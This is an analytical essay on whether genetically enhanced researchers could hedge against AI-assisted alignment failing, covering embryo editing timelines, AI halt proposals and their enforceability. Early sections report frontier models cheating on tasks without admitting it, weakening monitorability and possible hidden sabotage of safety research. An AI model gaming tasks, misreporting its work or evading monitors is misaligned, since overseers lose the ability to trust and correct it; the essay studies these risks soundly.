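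An example from mathematics suggests how much checking such a researcher's work might need. On 6 October, OpenAI published a large set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. A mistaken argument about how a superintelligence would behave might go undetected for years, because such mistakes are harder to find than mistakes in proofs.

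The agents are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* from METR's own tests of public models. If evaluators struggle to measure how good an AI is at research, they will find it even harder to tell whether it is hiding some of its ability.

The most direct evidence about bad research going unnoticed comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release. Every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, meaning that it pursued a goal by unintended or unauthorised means, such as exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

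Cheating on a task is different from scheming for power, and these results don't show that the models were sabotaging anything. But either could mislead a company that relies on AI for alignment research. If an agent exploits a flaw in an experiment without disclosing it and reports that a new safety method works, the company may build its next model on a method that does nothing.

In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties of frontier models that monitors depend on to catch such behaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI has also said that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems. In the same assessment, it identified more than twenty ways those methods could get worse, and noted that frontier models were already getting better at recognising certain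 situations that matter for oversight.

The evidence makes it less likely that AI-assisted alignment will fail because AI can't do research, and more likely that it will fail because people can't tell whether the research is good. Enhanced people seem best placed to fix the second problem. That problem also seems to depend fairly little on when advanced AI arrives, because the loss of monitorability that OpenAI describes comes with more intelligent models, whether they arrive in 2028 or 2048. Extra years would help only if researchers used them to find other ways to check the models' work.

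But the same figures also suggest that AI research is speeding up, which lowers the chance that any failure will come late enough for enhanced people to be there. OpenAI said in September that it couldn't assume alignment and safety would keep pace with capabilities, so failure through lack of time also remains a serious possibility. If this evidence lowered someone's estimate of the overall chance of enough time from 30 percent to 10 percent, the chance of a repairable failure would have to triple for the hedge to be worth as much as before. In the invented example above, half of all failures were repairable, so that chance could at most double.

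## How long it takes to produce enhanced researchers

If a strong enhancement method is ready at the end of 2031, Benson-Tilsen's 2022 model puts a solution to the alignment problem around the end of 2071, 45 years from now. In the model, parents conceive the first children in early 2032, the children turn 19 in late 2051, and their research then takes 20 years on average. Under the model's assumptions, there is an 80 percent chance that the research takes 12 to 28 years, which would put the solution between 2063 and 2079.

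This schedule is tight at the start because the laboratory work, safety trials and legal permission all have to fit into the first five years. The table gives a range for each part of the delay and the resulting date if only that part changes.

| Part of the delay | Range | Basis for the range | Date of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory development | 5 to 20 years | Benson-Tilsen's model and his funding request | 2071 to 2086 |
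| Animal and human safety trials | 2 to 10 years | A rough guess from how fast monkeys and children develop | 2073 to 2081, if trials start after the laboratory work |
| Legal permission | 0 to 10 years | A permissive country at one end, a ten-year moratorium at the other | 2071 to 2081, if permission comes last |
| Pregnancy | 9 months | Biology | 2071 |
| Growing up and training | 15 to 25 years | Benson-Tilsen's lowest figure and Bostrom's highest | 2067 to 2077 |
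| Alignment research | 12 to 28 years | The middle 80 percent of outcomes in the model | 2063 to 2079 |

Enhanced researchers would be ready around 2061 if every step took its shortest time, and around 2120 if every step took its longest. Some steps can overlap, though. For example, a company could apply for permission while its test monkeys were growing up.

Money for biology mainly shortens the years before conception, which are only 5 of the 45. Even if a strong enhancement method were ready today, the answer would come in 2066. Halving the time for alignment research would help more, bringing the answer forward to 2061. If enhanced people only had to judge research done by AI systems, they could start being useful around 2051.

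### What clinics and laboratories can do now

Clinics already sell the weakest form of enhancement, embryo screening. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, charges $9,999 to screen embryos and offers the service through more than 165 clinics, according to Ifeng's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The company predicts more than 30 diseases and traits, including IQ.

The predicted gains are small. In *How to Make Superbabies*, GeneSmith estimates that the best of two embryos would have an IQ about 2 points above the parents' average, the best of ten about 6 points, and the best of a hundred 10.5. These are around half of Bostrom's figures, which assumed perfect data on common variants. Both sets of figures fit a simple formula:

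expected gain ≈ σ × e(n)

Here σ is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and e(n) is how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of n random draws from a bell curve falls, on average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. GeneSmith's estimates imply that σ is about 4 points, while Bostrom's imply about 7.5.

A couple with five embryos could therefore expect to gain about 5 points today, in the middle of the 3 to 7 points that GeneSmith gives for Heliospect, the first company to offer selection specifically for enhancement. Perfect data on common variants wouldn't quite double the gain, and producing more embryos soon adds little because e(n) grows slowly. GeneSmith is an advocate, and nobody can yet check the predictions against adults because Heliospect began selling its service in about 2023 and the oldest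 children it helped select are about three.

Small IQ gains can produce several times as many exceptionally intelligent people, but still too few for the hedge. Suppose 3,000 average couples each have one child. Ordinarily, about 4 of the children would have an IQ above 145. If embryo selection really added 6 points to each child, about 14 would. If a stronger method added 50 points, which GeneSmith expects from 500 well-chosen edits, about 1,900 would. So the delay before the hedge can work starts when somebody has a method perhaps ten times as strong as the services now on sale.

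Embryo editing is a long way from 500 edits. The older form of CRISPR, the standard gene-editing tool, cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly. Previous studies found chromosome errors in up to half of the cells. Base editing nicks only one strand and changes a single letter. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim et al., June 2026) compared the two methods at the same two sites in the genome, one affecting cholesterol and the other fetal haemoglobin. CRISPR cuts often broke the chromosomes there or deleted long stretches of DNA. The team found neither kind of damage there after base editing.

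When the researchers injected the editor into embryos as a protein, 12 of 37 reached the later stages of development before implantation, compared with none of the 19 injected with RNA instructions for making it.

The edits were also uneven. With the protein, 61 percent of the cells had the cholesterol edit on both copies of the gene, 23 percent had it on one copy and 16 percent had it on neither. Seven of the nine embryos the team checked for this were mosaics, meaning that their cells differed from each other. A clinic tests an embryo by taking a few cells, so it can't be sure what the rest of a mosaic embryo contains. The problem grows with the number of edits. If five edits each worked independently at the 61 percent rate, only about 8 percent of cells would have all five on both copies. GeneSmith thinks five is roughly the most edits anyone can make this way, because the editors have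 only about a day to work and too many of them kill the cell.

Dieter Egli, who led the Columbia University team, says the team has since changed its procedure to reduce mosaicism, according to China Science Daily's *人类胚胎首次实现精准基因编辑* (2026). He still considers clinical use far off and firmly opposes editing embryos for enhancement.

A strong method would probably go through stem cells instead. A laboratory could edit the cells, grow copies, check them, discard the failures and make the next batch of edits, with no one-day limit. The difficulty is turning an edited cell into a baby, because stem cells taken from an embryo soon lose the ability to form a complete organism. A technique published in December 2023 appears to restore much of that ability in the cells of several mammals, including humans, and GeneSmith's plan depends on it working in primates. In early 2025, people promoting the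 approach said that primate tests would cost about $4 million and had no funder.

Laboratories could also try to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, a step that iterated embryo selection requires. The cells have to go through meiosis, the division that halves the number of chromosomes. By 2024, a biologist working on this had got human cells about three-quarters of the way through it. The cells also need the right chemical marks, because some genes behave differently depending on whether they came from the mother or the father. Mistakes in those marks can cause serious developmental disorders.

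Even a finished technique would take time to use. If each round of selection takes six months, ten rounds take five years, and the resulting embryos still have to grow up before they can do research. Selecting among cells right after meiosis, without growing eggs or embryos between rounds, could be much quicker.

The companies working on embryo editing are small, and most say they want to prevent disease. Ifeng reports that two American startups closed within the past year without announcing any scientific breakthrough. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up because its founders disagreed about where to operate. Preventive, in San Francisco, raised nearly $30 million in 2025 from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It says it won't sacrifice safety to go faster.

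A co-founder of Manhattan Genomics started another company, Origin Genomics, in March. Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that Origin is testing its technology on cells and wants to show that correcting disease genes in embryos is safe enough to be worthwhile. Nucleus, which supported the Columbia research, is more open about going beyond disease. Its chief executive calls an editing service a natural next step but doesn't expect one soon.

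None of this rules out a strong method by 2031, since the stem-cell work could move quickly with more money. But five years looks optimistic for a field whose best result on embryos so far is edits at two sites, with most of the embryos mosaic.

### Trials and permission

Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement needs fewer trials than most new treatments. Billions of people already carry the relevant gene variants, so researchers can learn what the variants do by comparing people who have them with people who don't. They can test the stem-cell techniques in animals, where results come quickly.

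Animal tests can show whether an embryo made from a stem cell grows into a healthy monkey, but not whether a set of 300 edits makes a person brilliant. The evidence that the edits would raise intelligence is statistical, and some of the variants may be associated with high scores without causing them. Nobody has studied a person with hundreds of favourable edits, so the predicted gain also extends well beyond the data. If the real gain were a third of the predicted one, parents and researchers might not find out until the children were at school, and correcting the mistake would then take another generation.

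Safety takes time to establish too. A monkey pregnancy lasts about five and a half months, and subtle problems may appear only a year or more after birth. Checking that the animals can have healthy offspring takes several more years. A cautious regulator might then allow a few dozen human births and wait until those children were five before allowing thousands. The hedge needs hundreds of researchers, so that wait would push the date in the example from 2071 to about 2076.

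The law could add no delay or a long one. Dozens of countries and regions ban editing embryos to produce "optimised" children, and the United States bars federal funding for research on editing human embryos, according to Huxiu's *科学家精确编辑人类胚胎基因* (2026). The University of Cambridge notes that even editing an embryo to prevent an inherited disease would currently be illegal in Britain. Last year, three organisations for gene and cell therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. If governments had adopted it at once, it would end in 2035, and the answer in the example would come in 2075, four years later than without the moratorium.

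Enhancement doesn't have to be legal worldwide to serve as a hedge, though. A few thousand couples could travel to one country with permissive rules, and the founder of Bootstrap Bio expected the first customers to do this. American attitudes may also be changing. Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses* describes scientists' concern that the country is becoming more accepting of editing for enhancement. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Alexis Komor, a pioneer of genome editing, calling the Columbia study a "gateway to embryo editing to do enhancements".

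Going around the law could still lose more time than it saves, for example if saving two years on trials led to a ten-year ban. Hank Greely, a bioethicist at Stanford, worries that rich people will try base editing too early and have sick children as a result. Such a scandal could lead the remaining permissive countries to close their clinics. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui's announcement of the first gene-edited babies in 2018 drew widespread condemnation, though GeneSmith says that all three children were healthy six years later.

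### Ways to shorten or skip childhood

Some people do important work before they are 20. Carl Friedrich Gauss showed how to construct a regular 17-sided polygon at 18, and in 2025 Hannah Cairo, then 17, disproved a decades-old mathematical conjecture. If enhanced people started serious research at 15, the answer in the example would come in about 2067 rather than 2071.

That saves four years at most, and perhaps less. Others can check a mathematical proof without trusting the teenager who wrote it. But enhanced researchers would be most useful for judging arguments that can't be proved. Experience may matter more there, and company leaders would have to take a 15-year-old's word over that of senior staff. Benson-Tilsen also expects qualities such as wisdom, persistence and philosophical insight to be harder to raise than intelligence. He hopes some of the children will happen to have them,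 which is one reason he wants enhancement to be available to many families. Some of the children will also prefer to work on something other than alignment.

Adult enhancement would avoid childhood altogether. Benson-Tilsen says he would work on it if he thought it could arrive sooner, and that he would probably join an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without one, he doubts it would be faster, for several reasons:

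- **Data.** Geneticists can learn from people already alive which variants go with high intelligence. Nobody has comparable data on treatments for adults, so researchers would have to try a treatment, wait perhaps a year and measure the result in a handful of volunteers.
- **The adult brain.** By adulthood, the brain has pruned many of its connections and fixed others in place. A child's development can also compensate for small genetic changes in ways that an adult brain no longer can.
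- **Access.** The skull, the immune system and the barrier between the blood and the brain all make it hard to get drugs, cells or electrodes to where they are needed.
- **Measurement.** Volunteers get better at intelligence tests with practice, and animals offer no good substitute. Even a treatment that worked might take years to show its full effect, as people learned new ways of thinking.
- **Demand.** Many parents want healthier children, and the same techniques would serve both purposes. Few people want brain surgery to become cleverer.

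Experience with gene therapy supports his point about access. Treatments that alter genes in a patient's body can cost $2 million or more, and the developmental biologist Robin Lovell-Badge says they are hard to deliver to the right tissue, as Ifeng reports. An intelligence treatment would have to reach much of the brain and probably change many genes at once.

These are good reasons to expect adult enhancement to be slow, but it could still produce enhanced researchers sooner than enhancing children would. In the example, enhanced children start research at the end of 2051, so adult enhancement would come later only if it took more than 25 years to develop. If it took 15 years, already trained alignment researchers could use it in 2041 and finish their work around 2061, ten years before the children.

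Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that adult enhancement might never work, whereas he sees a clear technical path to generational enhancement. How much that matters depends on the yearly hazard rate, h. A ten-year head start makes up for adult enhancement's lower chance of success as long as that chance is at least (1 − h)^10 times the chance for generational enhancement. That threshold is 60 percent at a hazard rate of 5 percent, 35 percent at 10 percent, and 11 percent at 20 percent. So the sooner someone expects the deadline, the more they should prefer a speculative adult method to a reliable generational one. Benson-Tilsen expects AGI late, so he has less reason to prefer adult methods, and he says he could easily be wrong about how long they would take.

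Whole brain emulation would skip childhood too. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would work in principle but would take longer than generational enhancement and be very dangerous. It is certainly far off. In 2024, researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Someone who could emulate a human brain might also be able to alter the copies to be far more capable, which would create some of the same dangers as AI.

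### AI that speeds up biology

AI could speed up some of this work by designing better gene editors, finding the conditions that turn a stem cell into an egg, or separating the variants that cause high intelligence from those that are only correlated with it. This gives advocates of enhancement an appealing answer to the timing objection, because faster AI progress would also speed up enhancement.

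The trouble is that the speed-up applies to only part of the delay. If laboratory development would otherwise take L years and AI makes it s times as fast, the answer arrives after

L ÷ s + 40 years

on the example's assumptions. When L is 5, making the laboratory work ten times as fast brings the answer forward from 2071 to about 2067. When L is 20, it brings it forward from 2086 to 2068. AI is therefore a much bigger help if the biology is hard. But no amount of it brings the answer forward past 2066, because children would still take as long to grow up and the research afterwards would still take 20 years.

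AI might also speed up that research, but in the futures where the hedge is needed, people have already failed to get alignment research they can trust from AI. Enhanced researchers could still use AI for the parts they could check, such as experiments and proofs. This might cut years from the end of the plan, but it wouldn't change when the first of them turned 19.

The more serious problem is what a large speed-up would reveal about the deadline. An AI that can compress a decade of biology into a year or two is probably close to matching the best human researchers in other fields, including AI research. Consider two invented futures:

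| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's help with biology** | Very large | Small |
| **Strong method ready** | End of 2029 | End of 2036 |
| **Deadline** | End of 2035 | End of 2060 |
| **Age of the oldest enhanced people at the deadline** | 5 | 23 |

The method arrives seven years sooner in the future with fast AI progress, but the deadline there comes too soon for it to help. Someone who learned in 2029 that AI had just solved the stem-cell problem should welcome the advance in biology but worry more than before about having time to use it. A forecaster who combined the method date from the fast future with the deadline from the slower one would wrongly conclude that enhanced people would be 30 at the deadline.

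If AI sped up work on enhancement, that would not necessarily mean the deadline was near. A specialised model trained on proteins or DNA might help a great deal without being able to do AI research, so its success would be weaker evidence of a near deadline. AI progress might also stall just after AI became useful to biologists, or people might deliberately stop AI development at that point while continuing to use the systems they already had. In that case, AI could bring the enhancement method forward without bringing the deadline forward, unless the limits on AI also slowed biology.

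AI's help with biology also favours adult enhancement over generational enhancement, because adults don't need twenty years to benefit. If AI progress stopped at a useful level, a treatment for adults could reach working alignment researchers soon after it passed its trials. The trials would be the slow part. Suppose a treatment needs fifteen rounds of testing on volunteers, and each round takes a year to show results. AI that designs better treatments might cut this to five rounds and save a decade, but each round would still take a year.

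## Whether AI development could be held back long enough

A halt in AI development that began today would have to last about 45 years to cover the whole enhancement plan, even if a strong method were ready in five years. No government has yet agreed to a halt of any length.

### Proposals and agreements so far

The closest proposal is a draft treaty from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Members would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. They would monitor runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would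 have to keep them in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

The drafters want these rules to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. They suggest lifting them once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years and agree on which methods work. But according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), members would review the treaty every three years, and any of them could leave on 12 months' notice. A 45-year halt would have to last through 15 reviews and 11 American presidential elections. No country has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

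*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, a leading AI company, argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and alignment research can keep up. Anthropic expects that it would pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Anthropic doesn't say how long the pause should last, and nobody has yet built the means to verify one.

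Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, considers a coordinated pause unlikely because AI companies are racing each other and three of them are preparing to go public. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer said stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone".

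Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it doesn't slow AI development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. The accord mentions possible future laws but creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

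Two months later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. But OpenAI also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI had already called for coordinated action that could include slowing frontier development, in a blog post that also named an automated AI researcher as one of the company's main goals.

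| | What it would restrict | For how long | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI's draft treaty** | Large training runs, AI chips and research towards superintelligence | As long as the danger lasts, perhaps decades, but members can leave after a year's notice | No country has adopted it |
| **Anthropic's call for a pause option** | Frontier development, if other leading developers also stop | Temporarily, with no stated length | No verification system exists |
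| **White House Accord** | Nothing about the pace of development. Companies accept controls and audits. | No pause | Six companies have signed, voluntarily |
| **OpenAI's capability limits** | How far AI may exceed human ability | Until safeguards for the next step are ready | A proposal to other companies |

The companies' ideas might together delay AI development by a few years, which would help AI-assisted alignment much more than it would help enhancement. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might substantially reduce the risk compared with the current AI race, but they would prepare for a much longer pause because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

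### Whether rivals would both hold back

Carlsmith argues in a 2026 essay that the United States and China may be less bound to race than people often assume. The usual assumption is that each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, a country thinks the risk of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

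If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, since rushing lowers the risk of extinction and might let it win. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to that risk, and winning may not be worth it. So both rushing and both holding back are stable outcomes. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

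How much trust the country needs depends on how bad it thinks losing would be. Suppose each country is equally likely to finish first if both rush, which makes the risk 55 percent. A country that cares only about avoiding extinction should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above about 11 percent. If it thinks a world led by the rival is half as good as one it leads itself, with a shared outcome halfway between, the threshold rises to 46 percent. If it thinks the rival's victory would be as bad as extinction, it should always rush.

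Carlsmith argues that assuming the other side will defect can cause it to defect. He doesn't claim that real governments are in a stag hunt. Leaders who don't believe that AI could cause extinction would rush regardless, and might not want an agreement.

For enhancement, both countries would also have to keep choosing restraint for decades. If there is a constant chance each year that the halt collapses, its odds of lasting fall quickly:

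| Yearly chance of collapse | Halt lasts 5 years | Halt lasts 20 years | Halt lasts 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 64% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 40% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 10% |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.9% |

For a halt to have at least even odds of lasting 45 years, its yearly chance of collapse must be about 1.5 percent or less. Some treaties have lasted that long, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970. But India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since then, and a halt in AI development might fail completely if one country did the equivalent. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic mentions as a precedent for verification, ended when the United States withdrew after 32 years.

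### Why a halt gets harder to enforce

Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, that its inputs have many other uses, and that anyone who secretly continued development could take the lead. Earlier arms-control regimes took decades to build, and the company doesn't think there is that much time.

Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about verification. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and only a handful of companies can make them. They also estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research that their proposed treaty would ban, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They think the treaty would work if countries adopted it now, but that it will become less effective as chips spread and methods change. All the major countries would have to take part.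 Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Enforcement gets harder with time mainly because algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

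Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a halt, because fewer people would be working on AI and they would have fewer chips for experiments. But if algorithms became even 10 percent more efficient each year, the computing power needed for a given result would fall 1.6-fold in five years and 73-fold in 45. By then, a fifth of an H100 could do what 16 H100s do now, and MIRI estimates that an H100 has only 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. Inspectors who began by monitoring data centres would have to consider monitoring people's homes. Scher and colleagues want to ban research on algorithms for this reason, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor home computers.

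Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might not need large numbers of chips.

A government would also have trouble proving that its rival had stopped research. Carlsmith compares this to the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union secretly violated for years at many sites. He thinks a large coalition that controlled chips could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps much longer. But he calls the difficulty of restricting algorithms a potentially fatal barrier to a halt lasting decades.

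### Who would control the halt

Within one country, a regulator can approve or block AI systems without building any, much as aviation officials certify planes. Carlsmith thinks this is much harder between rival countries. If an American company asked an international body for permission to train a more capable model, the inspectors would need to know how the model works to judge whether it is safe. But American officials would expect anything a Chinese inspector saw to reach a secret project in China.

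Countries could avoid the problem by merging their AI work into a single project, or one country could become powerful enough to impose the halt on the others. Either could give very few people enormous power, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint. He also worries that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian countries during a halt, and that the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would be frightening.

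Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They say that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. Carlsmith accepts that ordinary AI development also concentrates power, and leaves open which danger is greater.

A halt for enhancement would make some of this easier. For decades, inspectors wouldn't have to approve more capable models, so countries wouldn't need to share their latest secrets. But the inspectors and their powers would have to stay in place for much longer. One safeguard Carlsmith suggests is a sunset clause, under which the arrangement expires unless members renew it. That would make it harder for anyone to abuse the system permanently, but each renewal would also be a chance for the halt to end before enhanced researchers had finished their work.

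### What a long delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The paper considers only the interests of people who already exist.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years with it if all goes well, because medicine would keep their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it immediately gives people a longer expected life than never building it when

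(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent.

People can also wait while safety improves, so Bostrom calculates the best time to launch for different starting risks and rates of progress. The best delay is usually less than ten years. It is short when safety improves quickly, because the risk soon becomes low, and also when safety improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. In the model, never launching is best only if the risk is extremely high and hardly falls. Valuing future years less makes the best delay longer, while expecting a better quality of life after launch makes it shorter. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

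Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date and a team of genetically engineered geniuses. His calculations assume that safety improves steadily, but enhancement would probably reduce the risk very little for several decades and then, if it worked, reduce it a great deal. His model can still estimate the losses from waiting that long.

During a 45-year halt, people alive now would live an average of 27 more years, and about a third would survive to the end. If enhanced researchers had removed all the risk by then, life expectancy would be about 480 years. Launching immediately would give a higher life expectancy if the present risk were below about 66 percent. If the halt reduced the risk only to 50 percent, that threshold would rise to about 82 percent.

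These thresholds depend heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's 40 years imply that 2.5 percent of people die each year, which Carlsmith considers too high. At Carlsmith's rate of 0.75 percent, the 66 percent threshold falls to about 26 percent. His rate is right for the next few years, but by the end of a long halt, people alive today will be much older and dying at a higher rate, so the threshold is probably between 26 and 66 percent.

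Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore support a 45-year halt purely for the sake of people alive today, if they were fairly confident it would work. That reason would not be enough for someone who puts the risk at 10 or 20 percent, though they might still support such a halt for the sake of future generations, whose interests Bostrom leaves for later work.

### Whether failure would lead to restraint

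A long halt might be more likely in futures where AI-assisted alignment fails, because clear evidence of the failure could persuade governments to accept one. MIRI expects that a crisis or near miss could create the political will for its treaty, and points out that such will is often missing until it suddenly appears.

A failure of AI-assisted alignment can make a halt to AI development more likely only if people notice it. A hidden failure, such as undetected sabotage, could even make a halt less likely, because reassuring results would weaken the case for stopping.

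Suppose a visible failure leads to a long halt in AI development 20 percent of the time and a hidden one 2 percent of the time, since people who don't see a failure have less reason to ask for more time. These numbers are invented. If half of all failures are visible, the chance of a long halt after a failure is 11 percent. But enhanced researchers seem most useful where AI produces bad research that nobody catches, and these failures are mostly hidden. If only a fifth of the failures they could repair are visible, the chance of a long halt in those cases is 5.6 percent.

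The events of September were a small test of how governments respond to visible problems with AI. The White House Accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The government responded by asking the companies to police themselves. This shows that alarming evidence can lead to audits without a pause, though governments might react differently to proof that alignment is out of reach, which would be much more serious than those failures.

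Even a visible failure might come too late for an easy pause, because AI would probably already be about as good as the best human researchers. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) gives several reasons why stopping would be harder then. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would fight to continue. It could be used to make AI more capable as well as safer, so research that once took a team of PhDs might take one person in a garage, and a secret project would be much harder to find. Scher and colleagues add that once such systems exist, governments have to control how people run them as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections.

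Dickens gives one strong reason to think a pause is possible. The public already dislikes AI, and if it starts taking people's jobs, their anger might create enough support for a pause to overcome the financial pressure against it. This wouldn't require anyone to notice that alignment research had failed, so it could also help if the failure were hidden. But voters angry about jobs might accept compensation or a ban on certain uses of AI, neither of which would stop companies from developing more capable systems.

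If a company's AI researchers visibly failed to solve alignment, its executives might instead decide that a slightly more capable model could succeed, and build it.

### Whether enhancement would make a halt easier to accept

People who propose a halt have to explain what it is for and how it would end. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify what would lift it and who would decide. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt a plan that doesn't explain how development could resume.

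An enhancement programme would help governments justify a pause in AI development. They could say that they were waiting for researchers better able to solve alignment, and the public could see progress as the first children grew up. Benson-Tilsen argues that a pause is wasted if nobody uses it to work towards a lasting solution. He also thinks that building AI would be harder to justify if there were a credible way to get the benefits people hope for from it without the danger. But he doubts that the effect would be large, because many developers probably want money, power or status and would find another justification.

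A small effect could still matter over such a long period. If the programme lowered the halt's yearly chance of collapse from 5 percent to 4, the chance of the halt lasting 45 years would rise from 10 percent to 16. The chance of it lasting five years would rise only from 77 percent to 82.

The programme could also reduce support for the halt. Some people who would sign a treaty against superintelligence would refuse if they associated it with designer babies. A government might suspect its rival of raising geniuses to get ahead in other fields. Politicians may find it hard to defend a plan whose results are 45 years away. Supporters could reduce the first problem by keeping enhancement out of the treaty, but they would then lose some of the benefit of being able to say what the halt was for.

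### AI tools for biology during a halt

A halt could slow enhancement research by restricting the AI that biologists use. MIRI's treaty would explicitly allow narrow systems for scientific discovery and medical diagnosis, and its technical body could authorise special training runs for medical purposes. People could also keep using existing AI models. But the treaty would prohibit new general-purpose models that might help biologists more, and a laboratory with more than 16 H100s, about as many as a well-funded university laboratory has, would have to move them to a monitored site.

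If the halt had no exemptions for biology, losing a tenfold speed-up in the laboratory could add 4.5 to 18 years to the plan, depending on how hard the biology is. Governments would have to maintain the halt for all of those extra years.

However, the exemptions would make enforcement harder. A model trained on DNA is easy to tell apart from a general-purpose AI researcher, but an agent that can plan experiments, write software and analyse the results is not. The more useful an AI is across biology, the more likely it is to have the abilities the treaty is meant to prevent. Governments could limit the problem by approving specialised models for tasks such as designing gene editors, and accepting slower progress on the rest.

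### Delays nobody chose

Enhancement could also gain time by accident. GeneSmith estimates that gene editing becomes crucial in 10 to 20 percent of futures, including some where an AI disaster or a war delays superintelligence. Anthropic thinks a stall in AI progress is unlikely, but it can't rule out a sudden loss of computing power or electricity.

A war over Taiwan is the clearest example. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, the supply of new chips would collapse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled all existing AI chips and the supply chain behind them, it might take a country a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. A war would probably cause a shorter delay, because data centres elsewhere would keep their existing chips, and there would be no treaty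 to stop researchers from finding ways to do more with them. The war would also increase military demand for better AI.

A ten-year delay would help enhancement only if the deadline was already fairly distant. If it moved the deadline from 2032 to 2042, a child conceived in December 2026 would still be only 15 at the deadline. If it moved the deadline from 2055 to 2065, people conceived in early 2032 would have about 13 years for research instead of three. A war that delayed AI could also cancel part of the benefit by closing fertility clinics or diverting money from the laboratories.

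An AI disaster might persuade governments to impose a halt, which could lengthen the delay. But the disaster would have to be bad enough to change their minds while leaving people in control, and the halt would face the same problems with secret projects and better algorithms as any other.

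## Calculating what the hedge is worth

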